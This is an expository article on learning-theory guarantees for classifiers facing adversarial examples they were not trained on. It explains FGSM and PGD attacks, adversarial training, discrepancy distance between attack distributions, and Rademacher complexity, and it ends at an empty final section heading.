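# Generalisation bounds against unseen adversaries using discrepancy distance and Rademacher complexity

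## Attacks as distributions, and what a generalisation bound says

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on the data it learned from. The bounds here concern classifiers under attack, where someone alters the inputs to make the classifier get them wrong. A developer can train a classifier on some attacks, but a later attacker may use others. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known guarantee about those other attacks, using a result from domain adaptation, the part of learning theory about models trained on one kind of data and used on another.

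### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, while its true label stays the same. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for tiny changes to correctly classified photographs that would make the image classifier AlexNet label them "ostrich". The changes were about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, too small to see. Random noise is far less harmful. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time under noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, while much smaller deliberate changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Images built to fool one network also fooled others, causing error rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks. An attacker can therefore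 compute an attack on one model and use it against another, which is called a transfer attack.

Researchers must define how large a "slight" change may be. They usually set a perturbation budget ε, which lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. For ordinary digital images, ε = 8/255 allows each pixel to shift by up to eight brightness levels out of 255. The budget is one part of the threat model, which specifies everything an attacker may do and know.

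Within the budget, the attacker looks for the change that most increases the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a cheap way to do this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes once, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and then moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

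$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(h(x), y)\right)$$

Here x is the input, y its true label, h the model and L the loss. Small changes to individual inputs can do so much damage because their effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the attack with ε = 0.25 gave one network an error rate of 89.4%.

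FGSM is a single-step attack. A multi-step attack takes a small step, moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the budget's limit, then computes the gradient again at the new point and repeats. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs one gradient calculation per step and usually finds more damaging changes than FGSM, because it can adjust its direction as the gradient changes.

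The natural defence is adversarial training, which means putting adversarial examples with their correct labels into the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM and cut that 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the procedure its usual mathematical form, a minimum over models of a maximum over perturbations:

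$$\min_{h \in H} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(h(x'), y)\right]$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the permitted version x′ of each input with the highest loss, and the outer minimum represents the developer's choice of the model with the lowest average loss on those versions. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so training uses an attack to approximate it. Training with PGD worked well on MNIST digits. An ordinary network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly and 6.4% after FGSM, while the PGD-trained network classified 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, PGD training gave only 45.8% accuracy under the strongest attack.

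Nine years of work have raised these numbers without closing the gap between clean and attacked accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the public ranking RobustBench classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% under a standard battery of four attacks at ε = 8/255. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the best of four robust classifiers examined in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) scored 79.7% on clean images and 62.3% under attack at ε = 4/255.

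### Why training on one attack may not protect against another

All of those scores are for the kind of attack used in training. The min-max formula covers every perturbation in the permitted set, but only if training finds the worst ones, and it covers nothing outside the set. Training can miss the worst perturbations, and an attacker can use one outside the set.

A weak training attack causes the first kind of failure. Instead of becoming robust, a network trained on single-step examples can reach low loss more easily by curving its loss surface so sharply around each training image that the gradient there points in a useless direction. The attack then produces weak examples and the training loss falls, but damaging perturbations remain within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues found this in an ImageNet model that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained on single-step attacks. The model's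 error under such an attack was 26.6%, but it rose to 64.8% when the attacker took a small random step away from the image before computing the gradient. Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. A digit classifier trained that way was over 90% accurate against the attack with the random step, but only 18% accurate against PGD with 20 steps.

Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its adversarial examples from other models that are fixed in advance, so the network being trained cannot weaken those examples by changing its own gradients.

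The second kind of failure occurs when the attacker leaves the permitted set, and solving the inner problem well does not help. Tramèr and colleagues showed this on MNIST with two models that resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. One was the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The other had no adversarial training and rounded every pixel to black or white before classifying. Rounding works because MNIST images are already nearly black and white. On average, only about 6% of pixels lie between 0.2 and 0.8, where a change of 0.3 could make them round differently. Under a multi-step attack with access to the model's parameters, the rounding model had an error rate of at most 11.4%.

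Then they rotated each digit by 20 degrees before running the multi-step attack. With rotation alone, error stayed below 5%. Rotation followed by the attack cut both models' accuracy to about 65%, and also flipping five random pixels per image cut it to below 50%. People can still read the rotated digits easily, so the labels remain correct. One could add rotated digits to the training set, but the attacker could then switch to another type of perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether anyone can list all the types in advance.

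The pattern has held up beyond two models on MNIST, which is an easy and rather unusual data set. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a set of ImageNet attacks, four of them new, that defences at the time had not trained on, and found that those defences gave little protection. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) is more informative because it separates near attacks from far ones. The study trained text-message spam filters on some ways of disguising spam and tested them on others. Protection carried over almost completely to disguises of the same family, but fell sharply for disguises that work differently, such as replacing letters with lookalike characters from another alphabet. If that is typical, a useful guarantee about a new attack should depend on how far it is from the attacks used in training.

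### What an ordinary bound guarantees

The usual theory of learning starts from a distribution D, the unknown process that generates pairs of inputs and labels. The risk of a model h is its expected loss on D:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(h(x), y)\right]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate on fresh data. A developer can't compute the risk because D is unknown, but can compute the empirical risk $\hat{R}(h)$, the average loss on m examples drawn from D. The hypothesis class H is the set of all models the training procedure could return. For a neural network of a given design, H contains one model for every possible setting of the network's weights.

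A generalisation bound connects the two kinds of risk. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, use a standard one for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in H satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \text{penalty}(H) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The penalty measures how rich the class is, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails because the sample is unrepresentative. Making δ much smaller loosens the bound only slightly. With 60,000 training examples, as in MNIST, and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.02, or two percentage points of error. Lowering δ to one in a million raises the term to about 0.033.

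The bound holds for every model in the class at once, so it applies to whichever model training selects, but this requires a penalty. For a single model chosen before anyone looked at the data, the sample average would be a fair estimate of the risk. Training picks a model because it did well on the sample, so its sample average tends to understate its risk. Suppose 1,000 models answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. On average about one of them will get all ten right, and its empirical risk will be zero even though its true risk is one half. The penalty allows for this kind of error, and it is larger the more models in the class could fit the data by luck.

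The bound also assumes that the test data come from the same D as the sample, since the empirical risk estimates only the risk on D. Suppose a second distribution produces inputs that D never produces. A model could be right on all of D and wrong on all of the second distribution without violating the inequality, and a larger sample from D would not reveal the errors. The rotated digits are a milder case. The average over attacked unrotated digits measures only performance under attacks on unrotated digits, however many are tested.

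### Attacks as sources and targets

Learning theorists encountered this problem long before it came up for adversarial examples. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, illustrate it with a spam filter trained on someone's office mailbox and then used on the same person's private mail. The task is still to detect spam, but the messages are different, so the filter may well mistake a friend's letter for spam. In domain adaptation, the source is the distribution that supplied the labelled training data, and the target is the distribution on which the model will have to work. There may be several sources. The problem is to find a model with low risk on the target, given plenty of labelled examples from the sources and few or none from the target.

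An attack defines a distribution over labelled examples. Each example starts as a pair (x, y) drawn from the clean distribution D. The attack computes an altered input x′ by a fixed procedure, such as FGSM on a particular network with ε = 8/255, and outputs (x′, y) with the original label. The attack distribution is the distribution of these outputs. Running FGSM on a different network or with a larger budget gives a different distribution, as does rotating the input by 20 degrees and then running a multi-step attack.

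Tramèr and colleagues treat the clean data and the training adversaries A₁, …, Aₖ as sources, where each training adversary is an attack distribution whose samples the learner trains on. The target is the unseen adversary A*, the attack distribution that the model meets at test time. Any theorem about several sources and one target then applies to known attacks and a new one, provided that its assumptions hold for attacks. This condition restricts what the attacker may know about the trained model.

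Treating attacks as distributions also changes the guarantee. The min-max formula considers the worst permitted change to each input. The risk on A* is an average over the examples that one attack produces, so it can be low even if that attack always succeeds on some inputs, or if other attacks within the same budget succeed far more often. However, the guarantee can cover attacks outside the permitted set.

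Domain adaptation fits this problem imperfectly in one practical respect. Mansour and colleagues assume that the learner has an unlabelled sample from the target, such as private e-mails that nobody has sorted yet, and can use it to estimate how far the target lies from the source. A developer preparing for an unseen attack has no sample of it, labelled or not.

The bound that comes out of the translation keeps the shape of the ordinary one and gains a term. With high probability, and for every model in H at once, the error on the unseen attack is at most the sum of three things:

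- the average error on the samples from the training attacks
- a distance between the training attacks and the unseen one
- a penalty for the richness of the model class, including the small allowance for an unlucky sample.

Tramèr and colleagues explain informally that a model robust to the training adversaries has bounded error on a future adversary that is not "much stronger" on average.

As a hypothetical example, if a model has a 5% error rate on its training attacks, the penalty is 0.03 and the distance is 0.2, then its error rate on the new attack is at most 28%. With a distance of 0.95, the bound would be 103%, which is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 100%. The developer can measure the training error directly and shrink the penalty by collecting more examples from the same attacks, but extra examples don't change the distance, which depends only on the attacks and the class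 H.

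## Discrepancy distance between two attacks

The distance in the bound has to limit how much a model's error can change when a new attack replaces the ones used in training. Let P and Q be the distributions of inputs that two attacks produce, leaving the labels aside for now. The simplest comparison is the l1 distance, which adds up the differences in probability over all inputs:

$$l_1(P,Q)=\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

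The l1 distance between two attacks' input distributions, P and Q, runs from 0 when the distributions are identical to 2 when the attacks never produce the same input. If the loss lies between 0 and M and the same rule labels the inputs of both attacks, any model's expected loss differs between the attacks by at most M times the l1 distance. Mohri proves this in *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms*. The difference in expected loss is the sum over inputs x of P(x) − Q(x) times the loss at x, which is at most M. For error rates, the difference is at most half the l1 distance, because any probability gained by some inputs is lost by others.

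The l1 distance counts every difference between the attacks, including differences that don't affect any model in H. It can therefore be large even when a model would still perform well after the change. Mansour and colleagues restrict the comparison to differences that could affect the models in H.

### From errors to disagreements

Suppose the loss is the 0–1 loss, which counts errors. A model h errs on the region a of the input space where h(x) differs from f(x), the true label given by the labelling function f. Its error rate on an attack is the probability that the attack's inputs land in a, so its error rate changes by |P(a) − Q(a)| between the two attacks.

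A useful distance need only consider regions that are the error region of some model. But error regions depend on f, which is unknown. Mansour and colleagues therefore replace f with a second model h′ from H and consider every region where two models in H disagree. If f belongs to H (the realisability assumption), these regions include the error region of every model in H. The largest difference in probability over these regions then bounds the change in error for every model in H.

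For a general loss L, the discrepancy distance is

$$\text{disc}_L(P,Q)=\max_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[L(h'(x),h(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[L(h'(x),h(x))\big]\Big|$$

With the 0–1 loss, each expectation is the probability that h and h′ disagree on an input from the attack, so the distance lies between 0 and 1. The formula does not use true labels.

The discrepancy is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so an attack close to a known attack is also fairly close to that attack's neighbours. It is not strictly a metric, because it can be zero for two different distributions if no pair of models in H is sensitive to the difference. Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, note that it is a metric for the usual regression losses when H comes from a universal kernel, whose models can approximate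 any continuous function.

### Thresholds on a line

A one-dimensional example is simple enough to calculate exactly. Inputs of class 0 lie uniformly on [0, 0.4] and inputs of class 1 on [0.6, 1], and the classes are equally likely, so any stretch of length 0.01 inside either interval has probability 0.0125. A model is a threshold that assigns inputs above it to class 1 and the rest to class 0.

The attacker pushes every input towards the middle. The small shift moves inputs by 0.05, which puts class 0 on [0.05, 0.45] and class 1 on [0.55, 0.95]. The large shift moves them by 0.1, which puts class 0 on [0.1, 0.5] and class 1 on [0.5, 0.9]. A threshold at 0.5 classifies everything correctly under both shifts.

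The two attacks differ on three intervals. Only the small shift produces inputs in [0.05, 0.1] and [0.9, 0.95], with probability 0.0625 each, and only the large shift produces inputs in [0.45, 0.55], with probability 0.125. These probabilities sum to an l1 distance of 0.25.

Two thresholds disagree on exactly the inputs between them, so the discrepancy is the largest difference between the two attacks in the probability of any interval. The middle interval gives the maximum, 0.125. Thresholds at 0.45 and 0.55 never disagree under the small shift but disagree on 12.5% of inputs under the large one.

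Suppose a developer trains on the small shift, where any threshold from 0.45 to 0.55 makes no errors. The worst thresholds, 0.45 and 0.55, each misclassify 6.25% of inputs under the large shift. At 0.45, the errors are the class 0 inputs between 0.45 and 0.5. The discrepancy is twice as large because it compares two bad thresholds with each other, while the actual error comes from comparing one bad threshold with the correct one. The loss-class distance, which compares models with the true labels, is 0.0625 here. Cortes and colleagues note that nobody can estimate distances of this kind without labels from the target. They also criticise the discrepancy as too conservative, since the worst pair may consist of models that the learning algorithm would never consider.

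The literature has several names for nearly the same quantity, with definitions that differ by factors of two. The d_A distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any region in a chosen family A. If A is the family of disagreement regions, this distance equals the discrepancy for the 0–1 loss. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) calls this family HΔH and defines the HΔH-divergence as twice the largest difference, so the discrepancy is half the divergence. The paper's H-divergence is also doubled, but uses only the regions that a single model assigns to class 1.

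| Distance | What it compares in the example | Small shift against large shift |
|---|---|---|
| l1 distance | every input, with the differences added up | 0.25 |
| Discrepancy, or d_A over disagreement regions | intervals between two thresholds | 0.125 |
| HΔH-divergence | the same intervals, doubled | 0.25 |
| H-divergence | everything above one threshold, doubled | 0.125 |

### The same attacks with a different model class

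In this example, the discrepancy for thresholds equals half the l1 distance, the largest value it could take for any class. A smaller class can miss the difference between the attacks entirely. If only thresholds between 0.1 and 0.45 are allowed, the discrepancy is zero, because both shifts spread inputs over that range with the same density and any two of these thresholds therefore disagree equally often under both attacks. Yet the threshold at 0.45 has no error on the small shift and 6.25% error on the large one. This is consistent with the theory because the correct threshold, 0.5, is no longer in the class, and without realisability a discrepancy of zero doesn't guarantee that the error stays the same.

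A larger class can produce the opposite result. Suppose the attacker applies the small shift and then rounds each input to the nearest multiple of 0.01. Rounding moves no input by more than 0.005, so it would hardly count as an attack on its own. For the full class of thresholds, the distance between the small shift with rounding and without it is about 0.0125. A very short interval around one of the multiples has probability 0.0125 after rounding and almost none before. Longer intervals give no larger difference, because rounding changes an interval's probability only by moving inputs across its ends.

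Suppose instead that H contains every function from inputs to labels. One such function always outputs 0, and another outputs 1 on multiples of 0.01 and 0 everywhere else. Before rounding, an input is a multiple of 0.01 with probability zero, so the two functions almost surely agree. After rounding, every input is a multiple of 0.01, so they always disagree and the distance is 1, the largest possible value.

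The discrepancy takes that value because the class contains a model that classifies every unrounded input correctly and every rounded input wrongly, and a guarantee for all models in H has to cover it. The distance between two attacks is therefore defined only once the model class is specified. The class of large networks is much closer to the class of all functions than to the class of thresholds.

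### Estimating the distance from samples

The definition doesn't use labels, so a researcher who can run both attacks can estimate the discrepancy from their outputs alone. The estimate is the largest difference, over all pairs of models, between the proportion of one attack's sample on which the two models disagree and the same proportion for the other attack's sample.

Mansour and colleagues show that this works if H isn't too rich. For each pair of models, the question "do they disagree on x?" defines a function with values 0 and 1. The ordinary generalisation bound applies to the class of all such functions, so a sample gives roughly the right frequency of disagreement for every pair at once. The triangle inequality then links the two true distributions by way of the two samples. For the 0–1 loss, with m inputs from one attack and n from the other, the result is that with probability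 at least 1 − δ

$$\text{disc}(P,Q)\le \text{disc}(\hat P,\hat Q)+4\big(\hat{\mathfrak R}_P(H)+\hat{\mathfrak R}_Q(H)\big)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2m}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$ are the samples, and $\hat{\mathfrak R}$ is the Rademacher complexity of H on each sample, which measures how well the class can fit random noise. A more careful argument reduces the factor 4 to 2. With 60,000 inputs from each attack and δ = 0.01, the last two terms add about 0.042. That is tolerable when the distance is 0.125, but it is more than three times the rounding attack's distance of 0.0125.

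No such result is available for the l1 distance. Two samples from the same continuous distribution almost never share an input, so the l1 distance between them is 2 however large they are. The class of all functions has the same problem, because some function always separates two samples with no inputs in common. The sample discrepancy is then 1 even if the attacks are identical.

Estimating the distance isn't enough to evaluate the bound either. In the survey by Redko and colleagues, the bounds based on the HΔH-divergence and on the discrepancy all contain another term that can't be estimated from unlabelled target samples. This term measures whether any single model suits both distributions, and it is zero if they share a labelling function that belongs to the hypothesis class. An unseen attack provides no samples at all, so the distance can appear in the theorem but can't be estimated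 until the attack is known.

### The cost of computing it

The sample discrepancy is easy to compute for thresholds. We sort all the inputs, track the difference between the proportions of the two samples passed so far as we move along the line, and subtract the lowest difference from the highest. With very large samples from the two shifts, the difference rises to 0.0625, falls to −0.0625 and returns to zero, so the discrepancy is again 0.125.

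Finding the worst pair becomes very hard with more dimensions. It resembles finding the classifier with the fewest errors when none is perfect, which Ben-David and colleagues describe as computationally intractable for most reasonable classes. Half-spaces classify an input by which side of a flat boundary it falls on. For these, Mansour and colleagues give a way to list all possible labellings of the samples in time of order (m + n)²ᵈ, where d is the number of input dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the exponent would be 1,568.

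The choice of loss makes a big difference. Take the square loss and linear functions whose weight vectors have length at most 1. The difference between two such functions is another linear function, with a weight vector of length at most 2. The discrepancy is then four times the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[xx^{\top}]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[xx^{\top}]$$

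which standard software finds quickly. This is also a clear case of different attacks at distance zero, since the formula depends only on averages of products of pairs of input coordinates. Two attacks that agree on those averages are indistinguishable to this class, whatever else they do.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on Source-guided Discrepancy* (Kuroki, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation needed for classification by fixing one model of the pair. It replaces h′ with the model that has the lowest risk on the source and takes the maximum over h alone. The source-guided discrepancy can't exceed the ordinary one, because it is a maximum over fewer pairs, and it still gives a valid bound of the same form. In the threshold example, it is 0.0625 if the chosen source model is the threshold at 0.5, and 0.125 if it is the threshold at 0.45, which has the same zero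 risk on the small shift. The reduction in discrepancy therefore depends partly on which of several equally good models training returns.

The estimate takes three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source data.
2. Label the source inputs with this classifier's answers and the target inputs with the opposite answers.
3. Train another classifier on these labels, giving each sample the same total weight, and subtract the sum of its two error rates from 1.

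A classifier that succeeds in the third step agrees with the source model on the source and disagrees with it on the target, which is what a large distance means. For support vector machines (a standard classifier with a well-behaved training problem), the computation grows with the cube of the number of inputs. For the ordinary discrepancy, Kuroki and colleagues had only an approximate method, whose computation grows with the eighth power of the sum of the number of inputs and the number of dimensions, so doubling both multiplies the work by 256.

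They also show why the H-divergence, which takes less computation, can mislead. In a toy problem in the plane, one source differs from the target only by a shift parallel to the class boundary, and a classifier trained on it makes no errors on the target. A classifier trained on a second source errs on 49% of the target. Yet the H-divergence (without the doubling) is smaller for the second source, at 0.49 against 0.69. The source-guided discrepancy ranks them correctly, at 0.27 for the first source and 0.49 for the second. In a test with digit images, the H-divergence between MNIST and a version of it with photographic backgrounds was always 1, so it couldn't distinguish clean copies from copies with heavy noise.

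Every estimate that relies on training a classifier can also be smaller than the distance between the samples, because training may miss the best classifier in H. An upper bound on error that uses such an underestimate may not hold. These estimates are better suited to showing that a distance is large.

### Telling attacks apart

Suppose a classifier g looks at an input and guesses which of two attacks produced it. Let H contain two models that disagree exactly where g guesses the first attack. A class that contains g and a model with a constant answer will do, and so will the class of thresholds when g picks out an interval. The definition then gives at once

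$$\text{disc}(P,Q)\ge \text{recall}_P+\text{recall}_Q-1$$

where recall is the share of each attack's inputs that g attributes correctly. In the threshold example, guessing "large shift" for inputs between 0.45 and 0.55 and "small shift" otherwise is right for 12.5% of the large shift's inputs and all of the small shift's. The lower bound is 0.125, the exact discrepancy. With more than two attacks to choose from, the same inequality holds for each pair. The recall figures should come from inputs that g did not train on, because a rich classifier can tell any two training samples apart.

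Researchers have built many such classifiers for other purposes. Many separate attacked images from clean ones, which is useful here because clean data are usually one of the sources. Their usual metric is the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random attacked image higher than a random clean one. If a class can express a detector with an AUC of u, the distance for that class is at least $1-\sqrt{2(1-u)}$. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 AUCs of 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack (a standard battery of four attacks), 0.888 for Square (which searches at random without gradients) and 0.880 for FGSM. The corresponding distances from clean data are at least 0.81, 0.76, 0.53 and 0.51.

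The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) did better still. It uses models that learn from images together with text, and its AUC for AutoAttack was mostly above 96%, which means a distance of more than 0.71 from clean data. A version trained only on PGD examples also recognised AutoAttack and another gradient attack well. Evidently these attacks differ from clean data in similar ways, so two attacks can both be far from clean data without being far from each other. Both detectors are complex, and a small image classifier may be unable to express them, in which case the figures don't apply to its hypothesis class.

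Detection rates for whole batches of images need more caution, because a test that pools many images can detect an attack almost every time even if each image carries only a faint trace of it. The statistical tests in *USAD* (2026) detected attacked data at rates above 0.86 for every attack tried on two large networks, but the distance could still be small.

Work on attribution, where a classifier identifies which attack was used, provides evidence about the difference between two attacks rather than between an attack and clean data. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) found that networks could do this better than chance for almost all the attacks it tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) trained networks to sort CIFAR-10 images into five attacks and a clean class. A ResNet-18, a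 fairly small image network, was right 57.5% of the time. They then added a network that estimates the perturbation by reconstructing the clean image and subtracting it from the input, and gave the classifier this estimate along with the image. Accuracy rose to 94.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 59.4% to 85.5% on the more varied images of Tiny ImageNet.

Both systems receive only the attacked image, so the reasoning from the rounding example applies to these real attacks and networks. The plain ResNet-18's recall figures give a lower bound of 0.32 on the distance between PGD and the patch attack, which confines its changes to a small square. The larger system's figures raise that bound to 0.998.

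The poor score of the plain network may also reflect a failure of training. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, used 17 classes: a patch attack, and four other attacks with four perturbation budgets each. A ResNet-50 trained on the attacked images averaged 54.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 15.6 percentage points over four training runs, so some runs identified the attacks much better than others. When they compressed each image with JPEG and gave the network only what the compression had removed, accuracy was 85.1% and varied by less than a point. (Their figure of 99.4% for the true perturbations doesn't bear on the discrepancy, since nobody can compute a true perturbation without the clean image.) Small budgets were the hardest to identify. Adding four smaller budgets for one version of PGD cut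 the JPEG-based accuracy to 72.1%, as one would expect if attacks with similar budgets are close together. None of the attackers in this study tried to disguise their method.

The most recent attribution result is for network traffic. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) disguised malicious traffic records with eight attacks and trained boosted decision trees to identify which attack was used. Accuracy was 97% on about 205,000 test records, and recall was at least 93% for every attack. The distance between any two of the eight is therefore at least about 0.86 for boosted trees of that size. This lower bound only requires that a separating model exist, so it holds even though, as Alatawi warns, the classifier can't recognise an attack outside the eight.

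Training on more attacks wouldn't have helped much. The classifier rarely confused one attack's records with another's, so each attack is at least about 0.92 away from an equal mixture of the other seven. If that attack were the unseen one, a bound containing this distance could not guarantee an error rate below 92%. Some of the separation may come from details as trivial as rounding, because the attacks altered the recorded features directly, without checking that real traffic could produce the values.

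The same study trained an ensemble of boosted trees on examples of all eight attacks. Seven of the attacks then never evaded detection, and the eighth evaded it 27% of the time. One model can evidently handle attacks whose discrepancy is close to the maximum, even though a discrepancy that large rules out a useful guarantee for the hypothesis class as a whole.

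## Rademacher complexity and the size of the model class

The penalty in the bound grows with the richness of the model class H. Rademacher complexity measures that richness by how well the best model in H can match a series of coin tosses.

### The definition and a small example

Take a sample S of m examples, z₁ to zₘ, and a class F of functions. Toss a fair coin for each example to get a sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity of F on S is

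$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\max_{f\in F}\left|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i f(z_i)\right|\right]$$

The empirical Rademacher complexity of a function class $F$ on a given sample is the correlation between random signs assigned to the sample points and the function in $F$ that best fits them, averaged over all possible signs. The expected Rademacher complexity, $\mathfrak R_m(F)$, is the average of this quantity over samples of size $m$.

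These definitions follow *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Zhang and Ye, 2013). Mansour and colleagues multiply the same quantity by two, and some authors leave out the absolute value. The factor 4 in the earlier formula for estimating the discrepancy becomes 8 in the convention used from here on, and the sharper factor 2 becomes 4.

Thresholds on a line are again easy to work out. Write the two classes as −1 and +1. On two points, a threshold can answer (−, −), (−, +) or (+, +), reading from left to right. Whatever the coins show, one of these answers either matches the signs exactly or is their exact opposite. The absolute value counts both as a perfect fit, so the complexity is 1. (Without the absolute value it would be 0.75.)

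Three points have eight sign patterns, and thresholds match or exactly oppose six of them. The exceptions are (+, −, +) and (−, +, −), because a threshold's output can change only once along the line. The best correlation with each of these two patterns is 1/3, so the complexity is (6 + 2/3)/8, or about 0.83. The class of all functions can match every pattern, so its complexity is 1 for any number of points.

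### Counting the models

For a class of M functions with values between −1 and 1, a short argument limits the complexity. Each function's correlation with the coin tosses is an average of m independent terms with mean zero, so it is usually no larger than about 1/√m. The largest of M such averages is bigger, but not by much. For any positive number s,

$$e^{s\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)}\le \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\max_{f\in F} e^{s\left|\frac1m\sum_i\sigma_i f(z_i)\right|}\right]\le 2M\,e^{s^2/2m}$$

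The first inequality holds because the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. The second replaces the maximum by a sum over all M functions and both signs, each of which contributes at most $e^{s^2/2m}$. Taking logarithms and choosing the best s gives

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2M)}{m}}$$

With 1,000 models and 100,000 samples, the complexity is at most about 0.012. With only ten samples, the formula gives 1.2, which is too large to rule anything out. This is consistent with the example of the 1,000 coin-tossing models that answered ten questions.

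The argument counts patterns of answers, so it also works for some infinite classes. There are infinitely many thresholds, but on 60,000 inputs they can produce only 60,001 different patterns, so the class's Rademacher complexity is at most about 0.02.

### Why the complexity limits the gap

Let F now contain one function for each model in H, which maps an example to that model's loss, a value between 0 and 1. Let G(S) be the largest gap, over all models in H, between a model's risk and its average loss on S. Training could return any of these models, so a generalisation bound has to limit G(S). The standard proof does this using concentration, a ghost sample and random signs.

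Replacing one of the m examples changes every average, and therefore G(S), by at most 1/m. By McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that G(S) exceeds its mean by t or more is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. Setting this bound equal to δ gives $t=\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$.

It remains to limit the mean of G(S), which involves the unknown risk. The proof replaces the risk with the average loss on a second, imaginary sample of m fresh examples z′₁ to z′ₘ, called a ghost sample. This can only increase the expected gap, because the ghost sample adds random variation of its own:

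$$\mathbb{E}[G(S)]\le \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{f\in F}\left|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big(f(z'_i)-f(z_i)\big)\right|\right]$$

Each zᵢ has the same distribution as its counterpart z′ᵢ, so exchanging them leaves the expectation unchanged. The exchange reverses the sign of the i-th difference. We can therefore toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to exchange it, which multiplies every difference by a random sign σᵢ. The sum then splits into a part for the sample and a part for the ghost sample, and each contributes one Rademacher complexity. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

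$$\left|R(h)-\hat R(h)\right|\le 2\,\mathfrak R_m(F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 1,000 models, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most about 0.03. The complexity accounts for 0.025 of this.

The expected complexity still depends on the unknown distribution. But the empirical complexity also changes by at most 1/m when one example changes, so we can use McDiarmid's inequality a second time to replace the expected complexity with the empirical one. The right-hand side becomes $2\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)+3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2m}$, which is the penalty in the ordinary bound from the first section.

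### Where the complexity enters a bound on attacks

The complexity of the loss class limits the gap between the error on the training sample and the expected error on the training attacks. To handle several attacks, Zhang and colleagues extend McDiarmid's inequality to examples from different distributions. The complexity penalty is then a weighted average of the complexities on each attack, and the confidence term is smallest when each attack's weight is proportional to its sample size. With 50,000 clean images, 5,000 attacked ones and δ = 0.01, that term is 0.0065 with proportional weights and 0.011 with equal weights.

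Rademacher complexity also bounds the error in estimating a discrepancy from samples, but here it is the complexity of the functions that record whether two models disagree. A class of 1,000 models has 499,500 pairs, each with its own function. Squaring the number of functions only doubles its logarithm, so with 100,000 samples the bound on the complexity rises from 0.012 to 0.017. Each attack's sample then contributes an error of up to about 0.04 to the estimated discrepancy.

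More data reduces both errors, though not the true discrepancy. Four times as many examples halve the finite-class limit and the confidence term.

The extra data must be new images, because attacking one photograph in a hundred ways yields a hundred training examples that are not independent. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound for examples of this kind, with a penalty that depends only on the number of original examples. All of this assumes that the attacks stay fixed while the model varies. If an attacker recomputes the attack for every model, the function class is different and needs its own complexity estimate.

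### Why the penalty is vacuous for deep networks

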